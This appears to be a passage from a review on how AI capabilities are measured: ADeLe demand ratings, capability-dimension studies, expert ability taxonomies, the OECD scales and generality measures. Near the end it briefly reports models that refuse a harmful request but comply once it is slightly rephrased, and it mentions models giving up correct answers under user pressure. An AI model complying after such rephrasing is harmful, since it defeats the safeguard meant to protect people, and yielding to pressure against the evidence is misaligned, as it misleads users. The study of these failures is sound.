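In the third step, the researchers fitted a success curve for each model on each ability, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. One medical question, for example, demands level 2 in identifying relevant information but level 5 in knowledge of applied science. It doesn't count towards the curve for identifying relevant information, because a model that gets it wrong probably lacks the knowledge. The curve has the same form as the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a level of demand in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the ability for knowledge of natural science was 4.3. If α, the curve's steepness, were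 1, the model would succeed on 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% at level 5. The 18 abilities together make up the model's ability profile.

An ability estimated this way is less arbitrary than a percentage of correct answers. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the questions behind its science curve correctly. If a tester added 500 copies of each level 5 question, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but the curve would stay the same because it uses one success rate per level. The estimate also doesn't use any other model's scores, so unlike the results of factor analysis, it doesn't depend on which models are tested together.

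The estimate still depends on what else the questions demand. A level 4 science question may also need level 4 mathematics. If more of the science questions in a new battery required such mathematics, a model's science curve could drop even though it knew just as much science. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure ignores the correlations between demands, and that these correlations vary with the choice of questions.

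The researchers also assumed that success is zero at level 20. They added an artificial point there and gave it half the total weight in fitting each curve. Some of the best models' estimated abilities are above 5, beyond the hardest questions in the battery, so the artificial point partly determines them.

The profiles make sense on the whole. Ability in the knowledge areas depends mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models are better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and understanding other minds, though the last result comes from only about 300 questions.

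The steepness of the curves also shows how well each ability name groups tasks. Curves for attention are steep, so a model that can answer questions at one level of demand will probably fail those two levels higher. Curves for knowledge of social science are much flatter, so a model's chance of success changes little from one level to the next. The tasks under that name therefore form a less coherent class.

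### Predicting success on new tasks

If the ratings capture what tasks require, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its only inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. A tree might first check whether a question's demand for logical reasoning is above 3, then whether its demand for knowledge is above 2, and so on until it reaches a prediction.

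They compared the random forest based on ratings with two predictors that used the text of the questions. One was another random forest, which received an average of standard numerical representations of the words' meanings. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the forest based on ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip.

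The table gives two figures for each predictor, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The first is the measure Hardy and colleagues used for how well a predictor separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second, in brackets, is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, where 0 is perfect.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word meanings | Fine-tuned Llama |
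|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings separate successes from failures as well as the fine-tuned model's do, and their probabilities are more accurate. On new tasks and benchmarks, they do better on both measures. Using a model's average accuracy gives every question the same prediction, so it scores 0.5 at separating successes from failures. This is good evidence for the defence, because the ratings carry over to tasks the predictor has never seen, while much of what the other two predictors learned from the text does not.

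The ratings' advantage over the fine-tuned Llama is much smaller for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the ratings average 0.70 for the six reasoning models, a lead of 0.02, and 0.77 for the nine other models, a lead of 0.08. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the two predictors are nearly tied at 0.710 and 0.704.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results on new benchmarks to gaps in their data. The training questions don't cover every combination of demands, and few are hard enough to challenge the best models. This may be right, but they haven't shown that more data would improve the results. On familiar tasks, the ratings predict success equally well for reasoning models and other models. So the relation between rated demand and success seems to change more between benchmarks for reasoning models than for others. If the ratings captured everything a task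 requires, that relation shouldn't change between benchmarks.

The results also don't directly test the ability profiles. A profile implies that a model will fail if a question demands more than the model's ability, but the forest can learn any pattern, including one in which success rises with demand. The researchers suggest that comparing a profile with a question's demands can also predict performance, but they recommend a trained predictor over this method. The table therefore gives more support to the claim that the ratings describe something relevant about tasks than to the claim that a model has 18 abilities at the estimated levels.

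Zhou and colleagues also expect an important share of the forest's success to come from volume, unusualness and the difficulty of guessing, which are not abilities. Volume matters even when each part of a task is easy, because each part adds another chance of error. A question made of ten simple sums demands no more quantitative reasoning than a single sum, but a model is more likely to fail it if all ten answers must be right.

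### Eighteen capabilities reduced to eight

Prunty and colleagues used similar ratings in August 2026 to work out which AI systems suit which jobs. They chose 18 capabilities from psychology and cognitive science, including working memory, planning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight). GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each rated more than 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks.

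For two capabilities, the two raters didn't agree on which questions demanded more of the capability. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.09 for attention and inhibitory control, and −0.03 for prospective memory, which is remembering to do what one has planned. The researchers dropped both capabilities. Agreement was highest for theory of mind, at 0.81, and much lower for working memory, at 0.39.

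The two raters were within one level of each other on about 80% of questions, even for the capabilities the researchers dropped. Raters can give close ratings without ranking the questions in the same order if most questions get similar ratings. This makes the 0.86 agreement in the ADeLe study harder to interpret, because it measures closeness. Zhou and colleagues describe the same figures as rank correlations in one place, which would be stronger evidence. They made sure their sample included at least three questions at each level, so the problem is probably less severe in their study.

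Prunty and colleagues then merged capabilities that tended to be in demand on the same questions, which left eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Capabilities it combines |
|---|---|
| Information integration and control | working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition, perception and pattern recognition |
| Action planning and simulation | planning, procedural memory, mental simulation, spatial reasoning and navigation |
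| Instrumental reasoning | causal reasoning, recognising what things can be used for |
| Social cognition | theory of mind, emotion perception and empathy |
| Four unmerged dimensions | episodic memory, semantic memory, language, object permanence |

Prunty and colleagues merged some capabilities because their method couldn't estimate them separately, so the eight that remain shouldn't be taken as the true number of abilities. They point out that capabilities can be distinct in concept and still occur together. Working memory and metacognition ended up in one dimension because the collected questions tended to need both or neither. Questions that taxed memory but required no thinking about one's own thinking could have separated them. This is another case of population dependence, in which the result depends on the sample of questions rather than the sample of test-takers.

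Zhou and colleagues faced the same problem and made the opposite choice. They kept some demands separate despite correlations above 0.8, because someone could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. This fits the defence better, because if abilities are classes of tasks, whether two of them differ depends on which tasks are possible, not on which ones benchmark writers happened to produce. But until such questions exist, nobody can measure a model's level on each ability separately.

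To estimate a system's capabilities, Prunty and colleagues calculated a margin for each dimension that a question requires, m = c − D, where c is the system's capability and D the question's demand. They combined the margins with a formula that gives the most weight to the weakest one:

z = α − log(average of e^(−m)), and success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where α is a constant shared by all systems. Suppose that α is 0 and a question needs two dimensions, with margins of 2 and −2. If strengths fully made up for weaknesses, the margins would average 0 and the chance of success would be 50%. If only the weakest dimension counted, it would be 12%. The formula gives 21%.

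They chose this degree of compensation because it best recovered the known capabilities of 20 simulated systems. The simulated systems followed the same formula, so, as the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't show that real systems do.

Prunty and colleagues also treat the levels differently from the ADeLe study, in which Zhou and colleagues intend level 6 to mean twice the demand of level 3. For Prunty and colleagues, each additional level multiplies difficulty by about 2.7, so level 6 is about 20 times as difficult as level 3. Both teams started from similar rubrics, so the rubrics alone don't determine how much harder one level is than the next.

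The six systems they tested, from Google and OpenAI, had similarly shaped profiles, high on semantic memory (remembering facts) and low on object permanence. But they don't assume that level 4 on one capability is as demanding as level 4 on another, which makes it hard to compare a system's memory with its object permanence. It is safer to compare systems on the same capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led mainly in planning and in integrating information, while the systems differed relatively little in knowledge and language.

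To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job, and for each activity divided 100 points among the five capabilities it needed most. The researchers then combined these weights with the capability estimates to score how well each system suited 18 activities, from coding to building rapport.

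Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the systems hardly changed between them. In this study, a single overall ranking would have led to nearly the same choices, because employees gave high weights to much the same capabilities for every activity, although the main argument for using ability profiles in the workplace is that different jobs will suit different systems. The survey asked how important each capability is, not how much of it the work demands, so the scores compare systems but don't estimate how likely a system is to do the work successfully. The researchers haven't yet checked the scores against performance on the job.

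### Whose difficulty the ratings measure

A road's length is the same for every vehicle, but a rating of how hard it is to drive in freezing weather would depend on which car the rater had in mind, because cold shortens the range of a battery car more than that of a petrol car. ADeLe's levels are meant to reflect difficulty for people. The people who checked the levels judged the questions themselves and didn't measure how many test-takers could answer them.

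A difficulty scale based on people still works for models that find every question easier, as long as the order of difficulty is the same. For example, a model with an ability above 5 can answer more than half of the level 5 questions, though by the rule of thumb only one person in 10,000 could answer any given one. A different order would be a problem, and comparisons of human and model errors on individual questions show large differences. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, which shares an author with the ADeLe paper, also notes that systems capable of advanced mathematics may struggle with a video game such as Pokémon. But across the ADeLe battery, models succeed less often as most of the rated demands increase, so human standards give a roughly correct order for models overall.

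Even a correct order may not describe what a model needs for a task. Prunty and colleagues concede that their ratings and surveys describe what a task demands of a human. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and procedural memory, while AI systems, they suggest, often succeed by statistical pattern matching. If so, a coding task could demand a lot of planning from a programmer and little from the system. Their framework can't detect this, and they say only comparison with results at work could.

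The digit span test requires working memory from people but not from a model that copies the digits from its input. So at least some ability names describe what a task requires only for a particular kind of solver. Knowledge requirements depend less on the solver, because any solver must get the information from somewhere.

Language models may also be unreliable raters. In the ADeLe study, GPT-4o rated the questions, helped grade the answers, and was one of the 15 models tested. If it rated questions as demanding because they were hard for it, the ratings would describe GPT-4o's weaknesses instead of what the tasks require.

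The results give little sign that GPT-4o's ratings reflect its own particular difficulties. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks, but it was also the most predictable with the two predictors that didn't use its ratings. On new benchmarks, predictions from the ratings beat those from the fine-tuned Llama by 0.086 for GPT-4o and by 0.106 for Llama 3.1 405B, so GPT-4o gained no special advantage from having done the rating. Its ratings also agreed with those of human raters, although these raters had co-written the paper and so were not independent judges of its rubrics. The results don't rule out a bias that many language models share. Such a bias could even improve the predictions, but the ratings would then describe what is hard for language models instead of what a task demands of anyone.

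The selection of questions is a more serious concern. Zhou and colleagues removed about 27% of their original 21,996 questions. They dropped those that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, subjective or paired with a wrong reference answer, and later those for which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. A researcher checked 50 questions whose reference answers GPT-4o had rejected, and agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about the rest. Some of the rejected questions may have had correct answers that GPT-4o failed to recognise. Removing them would leave a battery that matches GPT-4o's judgement more closely, and could make all the models look more predictable.

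Prunty and colleagues reply to the worry about circularity that the rating model acts as a classifier, not as a system under test, and that the rubrics contain human judgement. The point about the rubrics is good, but the claim about the rating model doesn't describe their own study. Gemini 3 Flash was both one of the two raters and one of the six systems tested, and it came second overall. They averaged its ratings with GPT-4o's, which should reduce any bias in its favour.

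### Whether the choice of names matters

Zhou and colleagues report that ADeLe predicts about as well with 11 broader categories as with all 18 rubrics. It also does about as well with only the six original rubrics that its random forest relies on most. A defender of the rubrics could argue that if many lists predict equally well, we may as well use one whose names people understand and can apply to new tasks.

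But then good predictions can't show that human ability names are the right ones. Suppose that a simple predictor scores each question by 0.3q + 0.5l, where q is its demand for quantitative reasoning and l its demand for logical reasoning. The same score equals

0.4(q + l) − 0.1(q − l).

Rating questions on overall reasoning (q + l) and on the balance between its two kinds (q − l) would therefore give the same predictions as rating them on q and l separately. With separate ratings, logic seems to matter more than quantity, but with the combined ratings, overall difficulty seems to matter most and the kind of reasoning much less. We can't tell from the predictions which description is correct, just as a factor analyst can't tell from correlations which of many equivalent sets of factors to prefer.

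Ratings do have an advantage over factors, because the rubric for logical reasoning defines what its rating means before anyone looks at the scores, whereas a factor analyst has to guess what a factor means afterwards. The claim that a question demands logical reasoning is therefore better supported than a researcher's decision to name a factor "reasoning" after finding it. It is still uncertain whether models fail the question because of the logic or because of something that tends to accompany it.

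The choice of list could matter more on new kinds of task, where qualities that used to occur together no longer do. For example, none of the 18 rubrics measures serial depth, so a long sum and a long chain of squarings might receive similar ratings. Zhou and colleagues intend their list to grow, so someone could add a rubric for serial depth and check whether it improves predictions on benchmarks left out of training. The new rubric might add little for the models in their study, because the researchers either prompted each model to write out its reasoning or relied on it to do so.

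## Ability lists for AI drawn up by experts

The ADeLe rubrics grew out of a list of 14 abilities that the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold published in 2019. Other experts have since drawn up lists for AI based on psychology, neuroscience and AI research rather than on correlations between people's test scores. These lists avoid some of the objections to CHC. But the experts still have to decide where one ability ends and the next begins, and they have mostly relied on research about people to do so.

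### Abilities that could come apart

Hernández-Orallo argues in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that a list based on human populations may suit machines badly. Two different abilities may look like one because they are correlated in humans, and two similar abilities may look separate because they depend on different genes or parts of the brain. He and Vold therefore merged several lists, which covered CHC's broad abilities, research on animal cognition, the main areas of AI, and the skills that earlier authors expected of a general AI. They kept two abilities separate if a natural or artificial system could conceivably master one and fail at the other.

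Their list includes several abilities that are not CHC broad abilities, such as navigation, emotion and self-control, modelling other minds, and metacognition. They left out processing speed, which they don't consider an ability. Their rule also changed some groupings. CHC puts deduction and generalising from examples under fluid reasoning, but their list puts deduction with quantitative reasoning and generalising from examples with learning.

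The rule is too permissive to settle the list alone. A pocket calculator can add but can't solve a logic puzzle, yet quantitative and logical reasoning share an entry. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that they also wanted to keep the number of abilities manageable. Experts' imagination also limits the rule. Few would have thought to separate repeating digits from reversing them before Gemini Nano did well at one and badly at the other.

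Experts later filled in questionnaires that linked the 14 abilities to AI benchmarks. The researchers couldn't use these links to estimate how good AI was at each ability, because different systems held the top scores on different benchmarks and the scores were on different scales. For example, a 90% success rate at recognising images can't be averaged with 570 points in Pac-Man. So they counted papers and media articles about each benchmark instead, which measures how much attention an ability receives but not whether the 14 abilities are distinct in machines.

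### How minds work instead of how people differ

Burnell and colleagues based Google DeepMind's framework on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models of the mind. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and self-control. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

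Some CHC broad abilities are classified differently here. Fluid reasoning is one type of problem solving, and working memory is an executive function because it requires memory and attention to work together. Processing speed is measured separately, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The researchers also dropped the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, which describes mechanisms in the human brain that AI systems may not share.

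Burnell and colleagues added text perception to their list of abilities. People take in text through their eyes or fingertips, while a language model receives it as tokens. This means the model doesn't need to recognise letters, but it also causes trouble with spelling. They propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

Evidence from experiments and patients concerns individual minds, so the inference from differences between people to how one person's mind works is much smaller. It also avoids population dependence, since attention can be listed even if people hardly differ in it. But it does not help justify the second inference, from a person to a machine.

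Burnell and colleagues try to describe what a system can do and leave open how it does it. But some of the distinctions they draw between abilities come from how the human brain works. They separate low-level perception, such as detecting edges, from high-level perception, such as recognising objects, because there is evidence that the two can be dissociated in people. They also treat skill learning as distinct, noting that people can lose the ability to learn skills separately from the ability to learn facts. A neural network need not divide its work in the same way. If the distinction between short-term and long-term memory is too specific to the brain to use for machines, these distinctions may be too.

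Some boundaries between human abilities seem to carry over to AI. Unlike the CHC-based definition of AGI, the DeepMind framework separates reasoning from social cognition. This fits Han and colleagues' finding of largely separate neurons for the two, although their evidence was weakest for social reasoning.

The researchers' proposed scoring method reintroduces differences between people. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the percentage of people that each system outperforms. Suppose that people's scores follow a bell curve, averaging 80 points with a standard deviation of 2 on a perception test, and 50 points with a standard deviation of 15 on a reasoning test. A system that scores 4 points below average on both would be at the 2nd percentile for perception and the 39th for reasoning.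 The percentiles correctly show how unusual the system would be among people, but the gap between them depends on how much people vary on each test. Hernández-Orallo prefers scales that don't depend on any population, and would use human percentiles only as a last resort.

The framework has not been tested. The profiles in the paper are of three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition still lack good benchmarks. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do, but acknowledge that researchers have not yet established how the faculties relate to real-world performance.

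### Basic and advanced abilities

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) based their taxonomy in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* on textbooks on cognitive psychology and neuroscience, then adapted it to language models. It has 14 domains, divided into 91 subskills. They dropped fine motor control because language models do nothing comparable, and split language into understanding what words mean and using them appropriately in context. They kept cultural competence and moral reasoning, which psychologists don't always treat as separate domains, because people in many cultures use these models and rely on them in morally sensitive situations.

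They also arranged the domains in three layers. Perception, attention and memory form the bottom layer, language and reasoning are in the middle, and planning and moral reasoning are at the top. A domain's layer depends on how early children develop it and which other abilities it draws on. Moral reasoning, for example, is above theory of mind because judging an action often requires considering what the person intended.

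Fang and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models develop as children do. But their layers make sense for a model only if its advanced abilities depend on its basic ones. Their own starting observation, that models can do well on difficult reasoning tasks while making mistakes in counting, gives reason to doubt this. They call this pattern "ability inversion". A model that reasons well without counting reliably may not need counting in the way people do. The researchers treat the layers as a source of hypotheses and acknowledge that they haven't validated the proposed dependencies.

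They used the taxonomy to classify 15,934 papers on language models from four major conferences between 2023 and 2025. Understanding meaning was a direct subject of 22.3% of the papers and reasoning of 21.3%, while six of the 14 domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. To find out which domains researchers study together, they calculated

lift = (papers on both domains) / (papers expected on both if the two were unrelated).

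Meaning appeared in 3,551 papers and reasoning in 3,388. About 755 papers would be expected to include both by chance, but 1,864 did, which gives a lift (the actual count divided by the expected count) of 2.47. For theory of mind and social reasoning, the lift was 30.84, based on only 62 papers. These figures are useful for finding neglected topics, but they can't show whether two abilities are related inside a model, because researchers may study them together only because they are interested in both.

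### Levels assigned by judgement

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, rates AI on nine five-level scales that it describes as derived from human psychology. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 requires every aspect of the corresponding human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, experts assign the levels from existing tests, competitions and studies, and fill the gaps with their own judgement. They rely on judgement most for social interaction and creativity, which lack formal tests.

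The OECD's first ratings, finalised in November 2024 and published in June 2025, put AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, with language at level 3 and social interaction at level 2. Models have improved so much since then that these ratings are a poor guide to current systems. Another 25 researchers reviewed the framework, but expert review doesn't test whether the nine scales measure separate abilities. The OECD also drafted an indicator for consciousness but left it out of the first release.

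Each rating describes the state of the art, not a particular system. A language model may set the level for language while a robot sets the level for manipulation, so the ratings together are not the ability profile of any one system. They also do not show whether abilities correspond to parts of a system or to differences between systems. The human standard varies too, since some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

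The table shows how the four lists treat the same aspects of cognition.

| | Hernández-Orallo | Burnell and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | combined with search | separate | separate | no scale |
| Memory | separate | separate | separate | combined with knowledge and learning |
| Metacognition | combined with judging confidence | separate | separate | combined with critical thinking |
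| Creativity | not listed | not listed | separate | separate |
| Bodily action | sensorimotor interaction, navigation | part of generation | fine motor control dropped | manipulation, robotic intelligence |

Some of the differences reflect the lists' purposes. The OECD wants to compare AI with the demands of jobs, many of which involve physical work, while Fang and colleagues consider only language models. But DeepMind left out creativity because it is hard to isolate and measure, whereas the OECD gave it a scale despite the lack of tests. Experts on human cognition can evidently divide it in different ways, so the research doesn't establish a single list of abilities even for people.

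### Measuring behaviour without a list of human abilities

Another option is to borrow the methods of psychology without its list of abilities. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose measuring a system's dispositions, or how it tends to behave, such as whether its confidence matches its accuracy, how easily a user can talk it into a false belief, and whether it keeps track of where its information came from. Two models with the same test score may differ in all of these. For example, one might give up a correct answer as soon as the user objects, while the other changes its answer only when it sees new evidence.

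Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin would vary the conditions for each system and look for regularities in its responses. Since this can be done with a single model, it could reveal a tendency that every model shares, which factor analysis would miss. They do not assume that the system is conscious or has a human-like mind. However, they also write of "latent dispositions that generate" a system's performance, which is open to the same objection as treating a factor as a cause. A model may agree with users for different reasons in different situations, in which case "suggestibility" would only name the result. In their abstract, they present the set of dispositions and a procedure for using them in deployment decisions, but report no measurements of actual models.

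Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead, which is how well a model performs across a wide range of tasks. They separate this aim from two assumptions that often accompany it. One, which they call stability, is that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence. The other, realism, is that intelligence is a real property behind a model's performance. If f(t) is a model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and q(t) is the share of all use that the task accounts for, generality is

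G = sum of q(t) × f(t) over all tasks.

Averaging scores across tasks requires no list of abilities, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and their weights. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample, and deciding what it should represent takes the same kind of judgement as drawing up a list of abilities. A single average can also hide a severe weakness.

Their second measure takes account of difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the model's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and h̄ the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. Then

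S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh and Γ = 1 / S.

S measures how widely a model's successes are spread across difficulty levels, and a higher Γ is supposed to indicate greater generality. The formulas give the following results for three invented models.

| Model | S² | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| A solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| B solves half the tasks at each level up to 4 and none beyond | 2.67 | 0.61 |
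| C solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond | 5.33 | 0.43 |

Comparing A and B makes sense because they have the same total success and A's is more dependable. But C can do everything A and B can, and it has the lowest Γ. The measure is therefore informative only for models with about the same overall capability.

Dhar and colleagues argue against realism by imagining engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. They claim that no finite set of numbers standing for "athletic intelligence" can capture the conflicting demands of the three sports. But three numbers, one for each sport, would reproduce a robot's scores exactly. A more useful question is whether far fewer numbers than tasks are enough, and the large general factor across language models suggests that one number captures much of the variation in their scores.

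They also present evidence that models' rankings on the ARC-AGI puzzles differ from their rankings in human votes on LMArena and on three practical benchmarks. This is a good reason not to use ARC-AGI as a measure of overall ability. But it doesn't show that scores on one task generally fail to predict scores on another, since most benchmarks correlate strongly with one another.

### The case for human categories and its cost

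The best argument for human categories is practical, since people already know roughly what memory, planning and social skill are, while a benchmark result means little to anyone outside the field. The OECD adds that human abilities change slowly, so a scale based on them can stay the same while AI improves. Factors found among language models can't provide a stable scale, because the models are replaced every few months.

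Human categories also let researchers compare AI with the demands of work. Economists often break jobs down into tasks, but there are thousands of tasks, and each usually calls on several abilities. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) calculates the gap between the nine ratings and the requirements of occupations. The gap is smallest for administrative work and routine information processing, and largest for jobs that need contextual judgement and an understanding of other people. These results are plausible, but they depend on the assumption that an AI system needs the same abilities for a job as a person does.

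These advantages require a level on a scale to mean roughly the same thing for a person and a machine, but they don't require machines to have human-like parts or to differ from one another as people do. When a person writes fluently about a subject, we can usually assume they have some understanding of simple questions about it, and a reader will naturally assume the same of a model with a high language score. Familiar names make the scores easier to read, but they also make this mistake more likely.

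A list based on human abilities can also miss abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of perceiving the world by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and producing images directly. The OECD distinguishes AI that does what people do, but faster or more accurately, from AI that does things people can't do at all. It leaves the second kind for possible future versions of its scales. The highest level on its nine scales is currently full human equivalence, so none of them covers an ability with no human counterpart.

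The list can miss weaknesses too. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin describe models that refuse a harmful request and then comply when the user rephrases it slightly. This failure doesn't belong clearly to memory, reasoning or any other human ability, and a tester working through a list of abilities might never look for it.

Experts can add categories for differences they already know about, as DeepMind did with text perception. They are less likely to think of an ability that people lack and nobody has yet noticed in a machine. Burnell and colleagues are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit their taxonomy, and leave the question of how to identify those abilities to future versions.
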